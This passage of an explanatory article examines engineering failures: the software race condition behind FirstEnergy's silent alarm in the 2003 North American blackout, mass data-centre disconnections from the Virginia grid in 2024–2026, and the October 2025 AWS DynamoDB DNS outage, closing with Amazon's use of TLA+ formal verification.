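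The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of the probe's problems, given enough time. But the probe's overvoltage protection had too low a limit, so it raised false alarms and helped cause repeated resets. A specialist had worked out the right limit before launch, but it never reached the software. The operators corrected the direction of the solar panels in flight but not the setting in permanent memory, so every reset turned the panels away from the Sun again. The radio also restarted with the wrong settings, and for four hours the operators could detect the probe's signal but could not send it commands. When the radio restarted correctly, the battery ran down within five minutes.

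Lunar Trailblazer was a low-cost mission, and NASA's board blamed budget and schedule pressure for much of what went wrong. A change of rocket had brought the launch forward, and the team focused on known problems. The board also found the same wrong axis definition in Janus, a cancelled mission whose spacecraft are in storage. It recommended correcting the definition and running the full panel test if NASA decides to use them.

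## The alarm that failed silently in the 2003 North American blackout

Unlike the software that steered Ariane 5 and Starliner, much of the software in a power grid's control room only informs people, and it can do harm by failing to warn them. On 14 August 2003, an alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without giving any sign that it had. Two hours later, a blackout spread from Ohio across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It left about 50 million people without power, some for four days, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

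### How a control room sees the grid

Sensors at power plants and substations measure voltages and power flows and report whether each switch is open or closed. A central computer collects these readings, often every few seconds. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so an alarm processor checks them and alerts the operators when a line disconnects or a measurement passes its limit. A second program, the state estimator, fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network to work out the voltage and power flow everywhere. A third, called contingency analysis, uses that model to calculate what would happen if one more line or power plant failed. Operators have to keep the grid able to survive any single loss of this kind.

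FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran those to the south. Two regional coordinators, MISO for FirstEnergy and PJM for AEP, monitored wider areas and were supposed to warn the utilities of danger.

### The afternoon of 14 August

The task force reconstructed the events from computer records, telephone recordings and simulations. In the timeline below, each percentage is the load on a line as a share of its emergency rating, the most the line can safely carry for a short time.

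| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm processor stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running it fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44 percent |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the first server, but the alarms stay dead |
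| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects, at 88 percent |
| 15:39 | The first of 16 smaller lines fails |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and disconnects, at 93 percent |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 500 generating units at 265 power plants are out of action |

For most of this time FirstEnergy's operators believed that their grid was healthy. At 14:32 AEP called to ask about the Star–South Canton line, which had briefly disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's computers showed nothing unusual, so its operators discounted the call. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming the event at its own substation, and got the same answer. AEP then dismissed its own reading as a "fluke". At 15:36 MISO called to warn about the effects of losing the Hanna–Juniper line, which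 had failed four minutes earlier. A nuclear plant reported voltage swings three times. At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

The lack of alarms was itself a clue that the alarm system had failed. Scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived during those 90 minutes, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules.

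Each time a line failed, its power shifted to the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating. After that line failed too, the power overloaded smaller lines, many of which sagged into whatever was underneath.

Sammis–Star, the last large line into the area from the south-east, failed without touching anything. The protective relay on a line divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result usually means that there is one. By 16:06 the voltage at the Star substation had fallen to about 91 percent of normal, and the current on the line had reached 120 percent of its rating:

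0.91 ÷ 1.2 = 0.76

The result was about three quarters of what it would have been at full rated load, low enough that the relay disconnected a line that had no short circuit. Relays elsewhere responded to overloads in the same way, faster than people could intervene. Much of the north-east then separated from the rest of the grid with too few power plants to meet its demand, and plants shut down to avoid damage.

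### Two processes writing at once

FirstEnergy's control room ran GE's XA/21 software. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained the defect in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at the same time. This race condition corrupted it, and the alarm program went into an infinite loop.

A simplified example shows how corrupted data can trap a program. Suppose that alarms wait in a list and that each entry records which one comes next. If two processes change the list at once, an entry can end up pointing backwards:

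```
intact list:     A -> B -> C -> end
corrupted list:  A -> B -> C -> B -> C -> B -> ...
```

A program that works through the second list until it reaches the end will never finish.

FirstEnergy's alarm program was stuck in a loop. It kept running but never got past the alarm it was handling, while new data piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for it. No instruction fails in a loop like this, so the computer has no error to report. In Ariane 5's guidance unit, by contrast, the processor detected the oversized number and shut the unit down.

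The operators could not tell whether the alarm system had stopped working or there was nothing to report. FirstEnergy had no separate monitor for the alarm processor. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data about FirstEnergy's lines and sending it to AEP and MISO. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same information by searching through their screens. NERC judged that losing the alarms would have been only a partial handicap if the operators had known about it.

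### Why the backup failed too

Investigators could not establish exactly why the first server failed. The stalled alarm program, data waiting to go to remote terminals, or both may have overloaded it. The system then moved all the server's programs to the backup, as designed. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

A backup that resumes where the first server stopped is useful after a hardware fault, because the data are still good and no waiting alarm is lost. But it also takes over any corrupted data. Unlike Ariane 5's backup unit, FirstEnergy's second server took over the damaged state of the first, so it would have failed even if the two processes had never collided again.

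Each server failure automatically paged the computer staff, but the staff did not tell the operators. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. When the staff restarted the first server at 15:08, its checks showed that every expected process was running, including the alarm program, which was still producing no alarms. The staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.

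After the operator's call at 15:42, the two groups discussed a "cold" reboot, which shuts down and restarts every computer in the system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have seen even less of it during the restart. A cold reboot early the next morning restored the alarms.

### Finding a window of milliseconds

At first nobody knew whether a software defect was to blame. The Blaster computer worm had started to spread three days before the blackout, and GE did not immediately rule it out, even though XA/21 did not run on Windows. About half a dozen GE employees worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to go through roughly a million lines of alarm code, a quarter of the whole system.

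The two processes could collide only within a window of a few milliseconds. To make a collision more likely, the team fed the program alarms in a laboratory and added delays in the middle of writes, which gave the second process more time to interfere. They reproduced the failure and identified the defect about eight weeks after the blackout. GE sent a fix to every XA/21 customer, more than 100 utilities. FirstEnergy installed it and sped up its plans to replace the system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

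Unum told The Register that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours in service without triggering this defect. A laboratory testing a single copy would need over 340 years to match that. Unum doubted that more testing would have found the problem, and Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute agreed that testing cannot find some defects. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed makers of critical systems who ignore research on how to build reliable software.

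Ordinary testing had little chance of triggering the error because the timing had to be so exact. A lock on the shared data would have prevented it, and a reviewer can look for a missing lock without having to trigger the error. Still, GE's team needed weeks to find the mistake when they already knew the symptom and which part of the program to search.

The three million hours are also weak evidence about the alarm system as a whole. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarms had failed before in other ways, and one said this was not unusual. The company therefore had good reason to install a monitor, even though it could not have predicted this defect.

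### How much of the blackout the software caused

The task force divided the causes of the initial failures in Ohio into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its operators' poor awareness of what was happening, its failure to control trees, and weak support from the regional coordinators. The alarm failure belongs under the operators' poor awareness, but none of the five failings in that group is the race condition itself. They are all things that FirstEnergy lacked:

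- regular use of contingency analysis
- procedures for keeping operators aware of whether their tools were working
- good communication between computer staff and operators
- effective tests after repairs
- a backup way of seeing the state of the grid

The trees are a better candidate for the main cause. All three large lines that touched them were carrying less than their emergency ratings. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that the three would have failed by chance within about half an hour on a calm day if FirstEnergy had kept the land beneath them clear. Neglected trees were therefore the common cause of the line failures, just as the stalled program was the common cause of the server failures. Without the overgrown trees, the alarm processor would probably still have stalled that afternoon but done no harm.

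FirstEnergy's grid was vulnerable in other ways, though. The company had not properly studied how low its voltages could safely go. NERC found that the voltage around Cleveland and Akron might have collapsed if a nearby nuclear unit had shut down that afternoon, even with every tree near the power lines trimmed.

MISO, the organisation meant to support FirstEnergy, could have seen the danger that FirstEnergy missed, but its own monitoring was also partly out of action, for unrelated reasons. Its state estimator gave bad results at 12:15 because its model showed a failed line as working. An analyst turned off the automatic runs while correcting this, forgot to turn them on again and went to lunch. By the time someone noticed, at about 14:40, another line had failed and the model did not reflect it. MISO did not get a sound contingency analysis until 15:41, when FirstEnergy was losing its third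 large line.

With working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have learned of the first lost line at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. They were then supposed to reduce the load on the other lines within 30 minutes so that the grid could survive another loss, but the second line failed 27 minutes after the first.

The operators' best remaining option was to cut off some customers deliberately. The task force's simulations indicated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand that afternoon and about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually cut off. The task force was less certain about how late the operators could have acted, and wrote elsewhere that it may already have been too late by 15:46.

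NERC estimated that FirstEnergy needed to cut 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of load and found that it had no way to do so within minutes. Its operators had no simulator training and had never dealt with a major disturbance. Working alarms would have given them time to act and a reason to believe their callers. That might have given them a fair chance of keeping the blackout within northern Ohio. But they would still have had to deliberately cut power to many of their own customers, using slow methods, before most people saw an emergency.

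If the computer staff had telephoned the operators at 14:54, the call might have helped almost as much as working alarms. The operators would have had 11 minutes before the first large line failed, and they could have watched their screens for trouble.

### From voluntary to mandatory rules

In 2003 the grid's reliability rules were voluntary. NERC identified seven violations connected with the blackout but had no power to punish anyone. Some of its rules were vague, and it had none on keeping trees away from lines.

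NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists features that the 2003 blackout shared with earlier ones in 1965 and 1996, including lines that touched trees, operators who could not see what was happening and inadequate training for emergencies. NERC had no effective way to check whether utilities acted on the recommendations made after such blackouts.

The task force's main recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. The US Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in June 2007.

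Two later NERC standards require a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. *TOP-010-1(i)* applies to the organisations that run the grid, and *IRO-018-1(i)* applies to regional coordinators. Such a monitor can use a "heartbeat", a small signal that the alarm processor sends at regular intervals, and alert the operators if the signal stops. The signal must depend on the program finishing its work, because a process can keep running without doing anything useful, as FirstEnergy's was during the checks at 15:08. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor must not cause the monitor to fail.

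## Data centres that disconnect from the Virginia grid all at once (2024 to 2026)

Northern Virginia has a high concentration of data centres, and large numbers of them have disconnected from the power grid at the same time on three occasions since 2024. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts on 10 July 2024 and again on 17 February 2025, and by about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026, but no blackout followed.

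In the 2024 and 2026 events, something on a power line broke, the grid's protective equipment correctly disconnected the damaged line, and the data centres' controls followed their settings. The trouble came from how these two sets of working controls affected each other. Investigators have reported no coding error like the one engineers eventually found and fixed after the 2003 blackout.

### Reclosing a line and counting the dips

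A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage for everyone nearby until circuit breakers at both ends disconnect the line. Many short circuits are brief, such as those caused by lightning or by a branch that brushes the line and falls away, so utilities use automatic reclosing, in which the breakers close again after a pause and re-energise the line. If the short circuit has gone, the line returns to service without a repair crew. If it is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. After a set number of attempts, they stay open.

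Computers can crash if their voltage dips for even a fraction of a second, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that take over instantly. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, which reviews the 2024 event, explains that the type of supply affects how soon a data centre returns to grid power. A battery system powers the computers during the dip and returns them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Another type uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch back to the grid by hand.

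The data centres' owners also told NERC about a control that counts dips. Typically, three dips within one minute move the data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. This presumably prevents it from switching back and forth on an unreliable supply, since the batteries last only a short time.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. An arrester is supposed to divert voltage surges into the ground, but this one caused a permanent short circuit. The breakers at each end of the line made three attempts to reclose. Both ends made their first attempt together and the later ones separately, so the voltage dipped six times. The timings below come from NERC's record:

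| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arrester fails | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | First attempt, both ends | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | Second attempt, end A | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | Second attempt, end B | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | Third attempt, end A | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | Third attempt, end B | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, but all six together lasted only about a third of a second. When the third dip brought the count to three within a minute, about 1,260 megawatts of data centres disconnected from the grid, and they stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the day's loss to this interaction between reclosing and the counting of dips.

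Different settings on either side could have prevented the loss. No minute contained more than four dips, so a data-centre control set to act after five dips in a minute would never have acted. A threshold of four would have delayed the loss by only about five seconds. If the grid's breakers had waited an extra minute before their second attempt and kept the later intervals the same, no three dips would have fallen within a minute, though the margin would have been less than half a second.

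### Why losing demand disturbs the grid

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When demand suddenly drops, the turbines keep supplying the same mechanical power for a short time, and the surplus makes the generators spin faster. The grid's frequency follows their speed, so it rises above its normal 60 hertz until the plants reduce their output. In 2024 it reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to normal.

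Voltage rises for a different reason. It drops somewhat as current passes through lines and transformers, and utilities compensate with equipment such as capacitors. Suppose the current lowers the voltage by 6 percent and the capacitors raise it by 6 percent. If half the current disappears, the drop shrinks to about 3 percent, but the capacitors still add about 6, leaving the voltage roughly 3 percent too high. In the 2024 event, the voltage peaked at 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

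Neither reading was dangerous. But NERC notes that grid planners had historically planned for losing large power plants, not for losing this much demand at once.

### The voltage rise that caused a second wave

The 2026 event was more than twice as large. According to preliminary findings from PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion Energy, the local utility, a mechanical failure caused protective equipment to disconnect a 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July. Data centres began moving to backup power, and demand dropped by 2,970 megawatts.

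The lost demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 megawatts of data centres disconnect in a small cascade. Across PJM's area, demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net loss of about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 percent. This is less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some demand had already returned.

PJM told power plants to reduce their output and used other equipment to lower the voltage. It brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. The preliminary findings do not mention a control that counts voltage dips, so the 2024 explanation may not apply. Many sites may have reacted to the first change in voltage instead.

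In August PJM reported no significant effects on the grid's reliability. In November, when asking for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote that the scale and speed of such events "posed serious threats" to the grid. The stronger language suited its request, but both statements can be true if the danger lies mainly in future growth. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030. If a fault disconnected the same proportion of 40 gigawatts as the July 2026 fault did of the existing load, the grid would lose about 15 gigawatts of demand. This crude estimate is probably too high, because a voltage dip mostly affects nearby sites and many of the new ones will be elsewhere.

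### Too sensitive or badly coordinated

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the 2026 fault had been cleared normally and said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". He compared this to an earlier problem with wind and solar farms. Their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid, also had settings that made them disconnect during minor disturbances.

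Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, defends the industry's choices in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a personal commentary in POWER Magazine. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers can be very expensive. The settings date from a time when the industry was too small to affect the grid. Savalia argues that "no individual setting was wrong" and that the 2024 disconnection happened because two protection systems had never been coordinated, not because the equipment was too sensitive.

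Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 event well. Most of the lost demand stayed connected or reconnected after two deep voltage dips, and disconnected for hours only after a third, similar dip, so better tolerance of a single dip would not have helped. Bernabeu's complaint fits the 2026 event better, since nearly 3,000 megawatts disconnected when the line failed and more disconnected afterwards because the voltage was too high.

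They disagree less about the remedy. Savalia wants data centres to abandon the counting controls and choose settings that allow for how utilities reclose their lines. In return, utilities should publish their reclosing schedules so that data centres can allow for them. NERC had also advised utilities to consider the possible loss of demand when they set up reclosing.

However, the owner of a data centre gets the full benefit of disconnecting early but bears only a small part of the risk to the grid. Staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into the building. It may also require new firmware or a redesign that takes several years, and Savalia concedes that some existing sites cannot do it. Without a rule that applies to everyone, an owner has little reason to make these changes before others do.

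### Why separate tests could not find the problem

If a data centre's engineers had tested the counting control by simulating three dips in a minute, the site would have moved to backup power, the computers would have kept running and the engineers would have recorded a success. Savalia points out that the data centres' own logs would not have shown the real events as problems either. If the utility had tested its breakers, they would have cleared each short circuit in well under a tenth of a second, made their three attempts and stayed open, as required.

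Running both tests on the same day would not have helped much, because the harm appears only when many sites act together. If one 50-megawatt data centre leaves the grid, the operators will hardly notice. The 1,260-megawatt loss was equivalent to about 25 such sites leaving at once. According to Savalia, the industry copied designs from campus to campus, so many sites were likely to respond to a dip in the same way. The shared settings were a common cause, like the identical software in Ariane 5's two guidance units.

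A computer simulation could have revealed the interaction, but it would have needed the breakers' schedule, the data centres' settings and a model of the grid. The utility did not know the settings, and the data centres' owners did not know the schedule. Each side could verify its equipment against its own requirements, but no requirement covered the combination. A runtime monitor, a simple checker that overrides a complex controller, would also miss such an interaction if it lacked a model of the other controllers around it.

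Planners can now make an assumption when they don't have a site's settings. Savalia cites guidance from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to assume that the site disconnects if the voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. In a simulation of the 2024 event, this would have removed the data centres at the first dip, but most of the lasting loss actually came at the third. The assumption is pessimistic, but planners using it would have seen that a single fault could remove a lot of demand. It also gives owners a reason to supply their real settings.

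The 2024 interaction was hard to foresee for anyone who knew only one side of it. The 2026 event is harder to excuse because the problem was known by then. PJM approved voluntary guidelines in 2019 for the similar problem with wind and solar farms. NERC published its review of the 2024 event in January 2025, and another 1,500 megawatts disconnected the following month. By July 2026 there was still no binding requirement for data centres to stay connected.

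### The rules so far

NERC's standards bind only the organisations it registers, which do not yet include data centres. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) moved to change this on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection. Its order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), requires NERC to submit the first standards for large computing sites, and rules for registering their operators, by the end of the year. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

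NERC (2026) drafted three standards for the first phase, covering connection studies and modelling data, the exchange of operating information, and the coordination of protective equipment. They could supply much of the information that each side lacked in 2024. The proposals passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). However, 26 sites of 49 megawatts with the same settings would be exempt, and together they could cause a loss as large as the one at the third dip.

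NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). NERC's first phase does not set minimum requirements for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add these in 2027.

PJM's own proposal does include ride-through. It also applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more and, if FERC accepts it, would take effect on 16 January 2027. An earlier version, PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), set these limits in September:

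| Voltage, as a percentage of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120 | None |
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | Indefinitely |
| 80 to just under 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to just under 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50 | 0.25 seconds |

Under the draft, a site could draw less power during a deep voltage dip but would have to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The longest dip in 2024 lasted 66 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time the draft requires a site to withstand at such low voltages. The draft also bans sites from disconnecting based only on the number of dips. A site whose equipment makes such a limit necessary must still be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. These rules would have required sites to stay connected through the whole 2024 sequence.

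Dominion also requires data centres to stay connected through six voltage disturbances, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, requires them to stay connected through only two consecutive disturbances. A data centre that disconnects at the third disturbance could therefore meet that utility's minimum and still behave as the Virginia sites did in 2024.

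How the rules treat existing data centres may matter more than the exact limits. PJM would give them a year to comply, but Savalia warned that some changes take several years. PJM said in its September draft that it was considering extensions. Texas has had ride-through rules since 1 August 2026, but they exempt sites that were operating by 14 November 2025 and many that had signed connection agreements by then. A draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rules as a baseline for future NERC requirements, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. If NERC copied the exemption too, many existing sites outside PJM's area could keep their present settings.

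PJM's area also has no rules for reconnection. If hundreds of megawatts of demand return at once, power plants have to make up a sudden shortage. In 2024, staff reconnected the sites by hand, and this did not cause significant problems. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast large computing sites can change their demand.

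## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out servers and databases in groups of data centres called regions. Its most popular region is Northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025). At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, software there could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 14:20 the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

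The outage took down hundreds of apps and websites, including Slack, Zoom, Snapchat and Signal, and customers of Lloyds and Halifax could not use their banking apps, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. The monitoring company Ookla received more than 17 million user reports, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). Microsoft's outage of November 2026, the largest since then, led to 7.8 million, according to UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week*. These figures count complaints, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

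A race condition in the software that manages DynamoDB's address had left the address empty. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other systems then faced a backlog too large for them to handle.

### Why so much depends on Northern Virginia

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as example.com, into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect to each other. If DNS returns no address for a name, programs cannot reach the service with that name, even if the service is working.

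DynamoDB holds data for AWS's customers and for AWS itself, including the system that manages the servers it rents out. Craig Howard, who works on the service, said in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that hundreds of DynamoDB tables each handle at least half a million requests a second around the clock.

Other regions depend on Northern Virginia too. AWS divides most services into a data plane, which does the everyday work, and a control plane, which creates and changes resources. AWS's *Global services* explains that some worldwide services have a single control plane, and that the ones for user permissions and public DNS records are in Northern Virginia. If the region fails, existing permissions still work elsewhere, but customers may be unable to change them. Hidden dependencies can also stop everyday work in other regions. During the outage, some customers of Redshift,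 AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the software look up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

AWS publishes summaries of its most serious failures, and at least 11 of the 18 it has listed since 2011 concern this region. Because this is the busiest region, a failure here is more likely to affect enough customers to make the list, so the high count is not necessarily a sign of poor engineering.

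### How DynamoDB keeps its address up to date

In each region, DynamoDB sits behind hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. AWS automated how traffic is divided among the load balancers, because the best split changes whenever engineers add capacity or equipment fails. A program called the planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and the share of traffic each should receive. A second program, the enactor, puts the plan into effect by changing DNS records. AWS runs three enactors in separate availability zones, which are isolated parts of a region, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

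An enactor works through a list of endpoints, the names programs can use to reach DynamoDB. For each endpoint, it builds a complete new set of records and then redirects the name to that set. It keeps recent sets so operators can switch back, and a clean-up process deletes the very old ones.

Each endpoint has a lock, and if the lock is taken, an enactor waits and tries again. Other AWS services keep locks like these in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team needed a system that could repair DynamoDB when it was down, so they stored the locks in DNS records.

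### How an old plan replaced a new one

Before an enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October one enactor passed this check and then fell far behind. The table follows the main endpoint, with invented plan numbers:

| Step | Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 110 and **checks that it is newer than the plan in use** | | 109 |
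| 2 | Keeps failing to obtain locks, while the planner writes many more plans | Takes plan 145 | A later plan |
| 3 | Still behind | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
| 4 | | Starts the clean-up of plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 5 | Obtains the lock and applies plan 110; **the check from step 1 is now stale** | | 110 |
| 6 | | Deletes plan 110 | None |

Demirbas, in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), calls this a classic flaw, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The lock did not prevent it because the slow enactor checked before taking the lock. If it had checked again while holding the lock, when no other enactor could change the endpoint, it would have found plan 145 in place and could have stopped.

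The team had expected enactors to apply slightly outdated plans now and then, which was harmless because a newer plan soon followed. But Howard said they had never considered a plan as old as this one. They expected the three enactors to wait roughly equally, and it was very unusual for the same one to have to wait several times in a row.

Even the empty address should have lasted only briefly, since the enactors were still running and the next plan would have replaced it. They could not replace it because of a rollback record, which operators used to see which plan to restore if a new one proved bad. Each update had to save the current plan in that record and install the new plan, and if either change failed, neither took effect. There was no longer a current plan to save, and the code could not handle this, so every update failed until people intervened.

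Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, points out that every mechanism involved was meant to make the system more reliable: the spare enactors, locks, clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and rollback record. Without the clean-up, for example, the old plan would have sent traffic to an outdated mix of load balancers, but customers would probably still have reached the database.

### Finding the empty address

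A program that asked DNS for DynamoDB's address received no error message, only a valid reply containing no addresses. AWS's engineers still knew at once that something was wrong, unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, whose alarm system had failed. But the responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms, and needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause.

Two earlier design choices also slowed the engineers down. Every DNS record had a long, random identifier, which software could process easily but tired people found hard to follow at night. Many of the recovery tools relied on the enactors, which had failed.

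Customers had trouble even reporting the problem. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information began returning invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it gave no usable response, but not if it gave a wrong one.

Engineers traced the outage to the DNS records at 00:38 and had restored them all by 02:25. Some customers had to wait until 02:40 because computers store DNS answers temporarily to save time, and some had stored the empty answer.

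### Why recovery took the rest of the day

The address was empty for less than a fifth of the outage. AWS gives times for the phases that followed, some of which overlapped:

| Phase | Pacific time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address is empty | 23:48–02:25 | 2 h 37 min |
| AWS struggles to renew the leases on its servers | 02:25–05:28 | 3 h 3 min |
| New virtual machines wait for network settings | 05:28–10:36 | 5 h 8 min |
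| Health checks disrupt load balancers | 05:30–14:09 | 8 h 39 min |
| Engineers gradually lift limits on requests | 11:23–13:50 | 2 h 27 min |

AWS's customers rent virtual machines, several of which can share one physical server. To keep its lease on each server, a management program has to check in with the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so during the first phase they failed and the leases slowly ran out. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

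When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. An invented example shows how such a system can get stuck. Suppose that it handles 100 requests a minute and that a request expires after five minutes:

```
2,000 servers ask for a lease at once
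after 5 minutes:   500 have a lease; 1,500 requests expire
                   1,500 new requests join the queue
minutes 5 to 20:   the system works through the 1,500 expired requests
after 20 minutes:  it reaches the new requests, which expired at minute 10
```

The system works at full speed but achieves nothing after the first five minutes. It could have finished in another 15 minutes by accepting the other 1,500 requests in groups of 500. AWS's engineers eventually did something similar. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 04:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the management program. The restarts emptied the queues, and every server had a lease by 05:28.

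Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, call this a metastable failure, in which an event pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the event is over. They rank such failures among the main causes of cloud outages. AWS had a similar failure in the same region in September 2015, when a brief network disruption overloaded a part of DynamoDB that tells servers which data they hold. That outage lasted six to eight hours, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015).

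Once AWS could start virtual machines again, another backlog left customers with new machines that could not connect to anything. Each new machine needs network settings before it can communicate, and these had queued up overnight.

The delayed settings then disrupted the health checks, which test the equipment behind AWS's load balancers and remove anything that seems broken. AWS was putting new machines into service before their settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The system removed this equipment, then put it back when it passed the next check. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays caused AWS's software to withdraw load-balancing capacity from whole zones. Connections failed for customers whose remaining capacity was too small. The relays in the 2003 blackout made a similar error when they disconnected overloaded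 lines that had no short circuit.

Engineers disabled the automatic withdrawal at 09:36. AWS says this resolved the connection errors, but it dates the end of the phase to 14:09, when it turned automatic withdrawal back on. Some Redshift databases remained unavailable until 04:05 on 21 October.

### What Amazon had checked with TLA+

AWS has long used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property under stated assumptions. Its engineers adopted TLA+, a language for describing designs precisely, in 2011. An engineer writes down the steps that each part of the system can take and a property that must always hold, such as "the plan in use is never deleted". A program called a model checker then checks whether the property holds for every possible order of the steps, including unlikely ones. If two enactors each take three steps, there are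 20 possible orders.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that AWS had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Its first big success was with DynamoDB. The engineer who designed how DynamoDB copies data and survives failures had tested it with simulated network faults, run it under heavy load for long periods and written informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model. The checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recovery steps that could lose customers' data.

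The shortest sequence that exposed this defect had 35 steps. Testing and reviews had missed it, which is unsurprising because even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length. Newcombe and colleagues warned against dismissing such a defect as too improbable to matter, because AWS had often seen combinations of events at least as complicated.

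In another system, a defect had surfaced only after months of testing. The TLA+ checker found it in seconds, then found that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed still failed under a different sequence of events.

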